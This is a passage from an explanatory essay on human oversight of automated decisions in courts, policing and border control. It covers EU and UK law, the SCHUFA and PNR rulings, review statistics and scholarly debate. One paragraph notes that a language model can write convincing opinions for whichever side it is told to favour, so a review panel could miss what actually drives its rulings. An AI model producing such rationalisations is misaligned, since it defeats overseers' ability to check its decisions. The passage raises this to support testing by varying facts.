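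Kenyans were more accepting of a computer in a smaller role. *The Rule of Law or Robots* reports on a nationally representative survey in which a judge relied on legal research by either a human assistant or a computer. People considered the ruling no less legitimate when a computer had done the research. One of the test cases was the bodaboda rule. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, 2,246 people took part, and the cases also varied whether the verdict followed the law's wording or its purpose.

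These results are compatible because the Kenyan judge still made the decision. People may not mind who does the research as long as a judge signs the ruling and agrees with it. However, none of the surveys asked people whom a machine had just convicted, and approving of an AI judge in a questionnaire has few consequences for the respondent.

Attitudes may also change with the technology. The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, whose argument Jotwell reviews, think the law's values develop along with its tools. They distinguish "equitable" justice, in which a judge uses discretion in an individual case, from "codified" justice, which applies a standard procedure to the facts. People who get used to quick, uniform machine decisions may come to see a judge's discretion as a kind of favouritism.

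### Judging the opinion, not the author

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, rejects most of these objections. He argues that we should assess an AI judge by its results, as we would a program that diagnoses illness. Because lawyers disagree about which rulings are correct, he would test whether its opinions persuade. A panel of experts would read opinions by the program and by human judges without knowing who wrote them. Volokh argues that we should accept the program if its opinions were at least as persuasive as those of the judges it would replace. In his view, its lack of compassion would matter only if it showed in the opinions.

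The test is attractive because it would stop people from excusing faults in a judge that they would condemn in a machine, and because it would expose a model that wrote nonsense. Volokh also suggests trying out AI judges in arbitration first, where the parties can choose them.

But such a panel would miss what Spamann and Klöhn's experiment found. The judges in the war crimes case gave respectable legal reasons, and nobody who read them would have guessed how much the defendant's character had mattered. A language model could pass the panel's review even more easily, because it can write a convincing opinion for whichever side it is told to favour. To find out what drives its decisions, someone would have to run the same case many times, changing one fact at a time, as the experimenters did. A court could run this test on a model overnight, before the model decided any real cases, but could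 never do so with a judge.

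## Laws that require a human decision

In most of the cases so far, governments and courts chose how much of a decision to leave to people. But the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, 2016), which governs how police and other criminal justice authorities use personal data, restricts what they may let a machine decide alone.

### What Article 11 forbids

Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least a right to "human intervention".

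The article therefore sets a default that a parliament can change. A country could pass a law allowing automatic speeding fines, as long as a driver could ask an official to look at the case. The official might look at the case only after the fine had arrived, so "human intervention" can be weaker than human review.

Banks, employers and most public bodies come under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 is similar but has more exceptions.

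| | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey it | Police and other criminal justice authorities | Most other organisations, including benefit agencies |
| When a machine may decide alone | When a law authorises it | When a law authorises it, a contract makes it necessary, or the person explicitly consents |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention | Human intervention, and a chance to give one's views and contest the decision |

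The police column does not include consent, so a suspect's agreement to let a computer decide her case would not make the decision lawful. The country would still need a law like the one England passed for online convictions. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise, so Article 22 would not necessarily stop a European government from automating the kind of work that went wrong in Michigan.

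Both articles depend on the word "solely". An agency might try to escape them by having an employee sign whatever the machine produced.

### When a score is the decision

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dealt with a version of this problem involving credit. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

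The Court disagreed. The German judges who referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court held that in those circumstances, calculating the score was itself an automated decision, so SCHUFA could calculate scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank would have to explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains.

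The result depended heavily on how banks used the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal commentary, described whether a score could count as a decision as less clear than whether the other conditions were met. It noted that the Court relied on the German judges' description of what lenders did with scores. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, SCHUFA might have won.

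The ruling interprets the GDPR, but the corresponding article of the police directive uses very similar words. If courts read the two articles the same way, a facial recognition match that officers almost always acted on could count as an automated decision, even though an officer made the arrest.

Proving that officers relied on the match would be difficult. The judge in the Dane County bail trial agreed with the tool almost as often without seeing its recommendation as after seeing it. People can agree with a machine because they follow it or because they would have reached the same answer anyway, and a court needs some evidence of which happened.

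### Reviewing matches on airline passengers

EU law goes further for airline passengers and requires a person to review every match that a computer finds in their booking records. Airlines send these records to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit one or two days before a flight. The computer compares them with police databases and with patterns that officials have set in advance. The European Commission (2020) gives examples such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay.

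The passenger records directive requires a person to review every match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. The aim is to catch errors, such as flagging a passenger who has the same name as a wanted man. The reviewer passes confirmed matches to the police or border authorities, who decide what to do.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the whole system. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19 Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the directive but limited the powers it gives to what is strictly necessary. Several of the limits concern the reviewer:

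- Countries must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for checking a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, an analysis of the ruling.
- The unit may not pass on a match if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, as the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) explains.
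- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, although officials need not show them the criteria during the administrative procedure.
- A court reviewing the decision must be able to examine all the evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them.

EU Reporter adds that the Court ruled out self-learning systems for this work. A reviewer can check a passenger against a pattern that an official wrote down, but would struggle to do so if the program kept changing the pattern on its own.

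The European Commission published figures on how many matches survived the review.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers the computers flagged | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers reviewers passed on | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flagged passengers whom reviewers cleared | about 84% | about 81% |

In 2019, the computers flagged about 5,900 of every million passengers. Reviewers cleared about 4,800 of them and forwarded the other 1,100. Without the review, border police could have stopped more than five times as many people.

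The Commission argued that these percentages showed a well-targeted system because it left almost all passengers alone. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), from a network of digital rights groups, emphasises that the Court found five in six automated identifications to be wrong. As with the error rates in Western Australia, the denominators differ. The Commission divides by everyone checked, while EDRi divides only by those flagged, and EDRi's method is the better measure of whether reviewers are needed.

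The Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) describes Germany's passenger data system, which covers all flights into and out of the EU and selected routes within it. heise online's *BKA* reports that the system processed 548 million records on about 153 million passengers in 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
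| Matches with police databases | 207,409 | – |
| Passed to border authorities after review | about 90,000 | 43% |
| Cases with a measure against a wanted or watched person | 10,426 | 12% |

These figures come from the Bundestag. The measures range from discreet observation to arrest, and heise online reports that 1,525 suspects were arrested. German reviewers rejected 57% of matches, less than the European average for 2019, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the German total leaves out matches with suspicious patterns. The drop from 90,000 to 10,426 doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong in the other cases, because border police may have decided that some correct matches needed no action.

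This is good evidence that a legal duty can produce real review, because reviewers who rubber-stamped the computer's output would not have rejected most of it. The German reviewers' task was easier than comparing two similar faces, since a date of birth can often show that two people with the same name are different. Germany's budget also funded at least 217 posts for the work. That is fewer than 1,000 database matches a year for each post, or about four per working day, although the staff had other work too.

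But the figures count disagreements rather than mistakes. Nobody knows how many of the passengers reviewers cleared were criminals. The European Commission found that police in some countries rarely told the units what happened to the people the units had referred to them, so reviewers there had little chance to learn from their errors.

The Court also never decided how many false positives would be too many (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A country could let its computers flag ten times as many people and still comply with the duty to review, as long as it hired enough reviewers.

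### The AI Act's two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many used by police and courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must assign this role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

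The Act adds a stricter rule for software that remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to wrongful detention.

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts half of the false matches she sees. A quarter of the false matches will get past both reviewers if their errors are unrelated, but half will if the same lookalikes fool both. Two people who study the same pair of photographs will probably share many errors, so separate evidence of the kind Detroit's settlement requires would help more than a second reviewer.

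None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for police and court systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's ban on predicting individual crime from profiling alone already applies, and so does Article 11 of the police directive.

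### How Britain changed the default

Britain copied the European rule into its Data Protection Act 2018. Police could not take a significant decision by machine alone unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets police automate these decisions without a specific law that allows it. As safeguards, police must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

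The older, stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, which includes information about race or health and facial data used to identify someone. The police can fully automate a decision based on such data only if a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

Police can also withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid harming an investigation or to protect national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect could therefore be subject to an automated decision without knowing it, and her only protection would be a review by an official she never met and whose mistakes she could not correct.

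The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The Act defines an automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. This is clearer than the European word "solely", because a signature on an unread form isn't meaningful involvement. But the definition now matters less, since decisions without meaningful involvement require safeguards instead of being banned.

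Supporters of the change can argue that an agency shouldn't need a new statute to automate something trivial, and that a right to challenge a decision protects people better than a bored official who approves everything. But a right that people have to exercise themselves is least useful to those who have the most trouble dealing with officials. In the Australian and Michigan cases, many people never managed to answer the accusation, which is a reason to doubt the second argument.

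### Green, Elish and Lobel on keeping people in the loop

Ben Green, an American researcher on government and technology, thinks laws like these often do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two faults. People mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools they should have rejected, since they can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Loomis ruling, which relied on judges to treat a secret score with care, is a good example.

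His claim about what people can do is too broad to fit all the evidence here. Reviewers of passenger data and of Queensland's traffic photographs rejected most of what they saw. The claim fits better where reviewers have to make a forecast or compare faces. Most bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works before adopting one. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject the algorithm. This process would have caught Robodebt more reliably than an officer reading each file if the department had described the scheme honestly, but it did not do so even to the Cabinet.

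Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, worries more about what happens to the person in the loop. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person absorbs the blame and protects the machine's reputation. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots in control of an aircraft whose speed readings had failed. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots rather than on the automation that had left them with little practice for that moment.

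An English police employee who approved a speeding notice from a lagging camera was in a similar position. She had signed off on a false accusation, but she could not have known that from the file. The blame went mainly to National Highways and its chief executive, so the person closest to the error is not always the one blamed. That person is at greater risk of blame when only one case has come to light and nobody has yet found the fault that explains it.

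Her argument does not excuse everyone who works with a machine. The detective in the Robert Williams case, for example, could have asked Williams where he was on the day of the theft. A fair test is whether the person had a realistic chance to prevent the error, given what their employer provided.

Orly Lobel, an American law professor, disputes the assumption that adding a person makes a decision safer. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she argues that lawmakers focus on the harm machines do and tend to compare machines with perfection rather than with the people who would otherwise decide. She would design systems to exclude people where they make the results worse.

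The racial bias in Virginia judges' departures from the sentencing score and in Florida's speeding tickets supports her argument. A law that requires a human to make such decisions also lets that person's prejudices affect them.

But Lobel's argument depends on knowing that people make the results worse, and an agency can't know that until it has measured results with and without them. Average error rates can also hide the cases that matter most. A reviewer who makes slightly more errors than the program on ordinary files may still be the only one to notice that a whole batch has the wrong date. Lobel's case is strongest for narrow, frequent decisions where someone can check the results later, and weakest for sentencing, where nobody can check them.

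Lobel and Green disagree less than they seem to. Both reject the habit of adding a human to every system and assuming that this makes it safe, and both require evidence about how people and machines perform together. When that evidence is bad, Lobel tends to question the human where Green would question the machine.

### What meaningful review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine each case before approving it. Managers can estimate the time available per case before they introduce a system by dividing the available staff hours by the expected number of cases. Vos gives the example of a judge who has 1,000 machine decisions to approve. Even if the judge spent a full eight-hour day on them, each would get less than 30 seconds.

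She also needs information that did not come from the machine, such as the log of a road sign or an employer's pay records. The person affected needs some of it too, because they often know facts that no official does. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. In the finished cases, people with at least some access to the evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without access won one of 11.

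Stewart accepts that the gap almost certainly reflects selection, since people with strong claims find good lawyers, who are better at getting evidence. A single researcher also classified all the cases. For both reasons, the gap does not prove that access helps people win cases. Stewart proposes letting people rerun the system with different inputs to see whether the result changes, without revealing its code. An Australian who entered her actual pay for each fortnight, instead of the average, would have seen her debt disappear.

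Authority is harder to measure. A reviewer may have the formal power to reject a machine's output but expect trouble from her manager if she uses it often. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model what a sensible official does when she has only a limited number of overrides. She should use one now only if

benefit of overriding now ≥ value of the remaining cases with all her overrides − value of those cases with one fewer

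Suppose she has one override left and two cases left to decide. The recommendation is right in half of all cases, and overriding it in the other half brings an average benefit of 10 units. Saving the override for the last case is therefore worth 0.5 × 10, or 5 units. If overriding the current case would bring a benefit of 4 units, she should let the recommendation stand, even though she knows it is wrong.

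Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers can depart from the usual rule for assigning places. The researchers had to infer that rule from past decisions. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of one kind of housing when places in it came free. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing patterns could explain that. An official's override rate can therefore depend on how many beds are free as well as how often the recommendations are wrong.

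For that reason, an agency needs to record how often reviewers reject the machine's output, but that record is not enough. A 2% rejection rate could mean that the machine is very accurate or that reviewers are not checking its work. The agency can find out by planting cases it knows to be wrong among the real ones. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted false matches, a low rejection rate is reassuring. If they catch only five, the machine is in effect making the decisions, even if the person who signs them is legally the decision-maker. The agency could also have reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer, as the researchers did with the judge in Dane County, and compare those decisions with ones made after seeing it to measure how much the machine influences reviewers.
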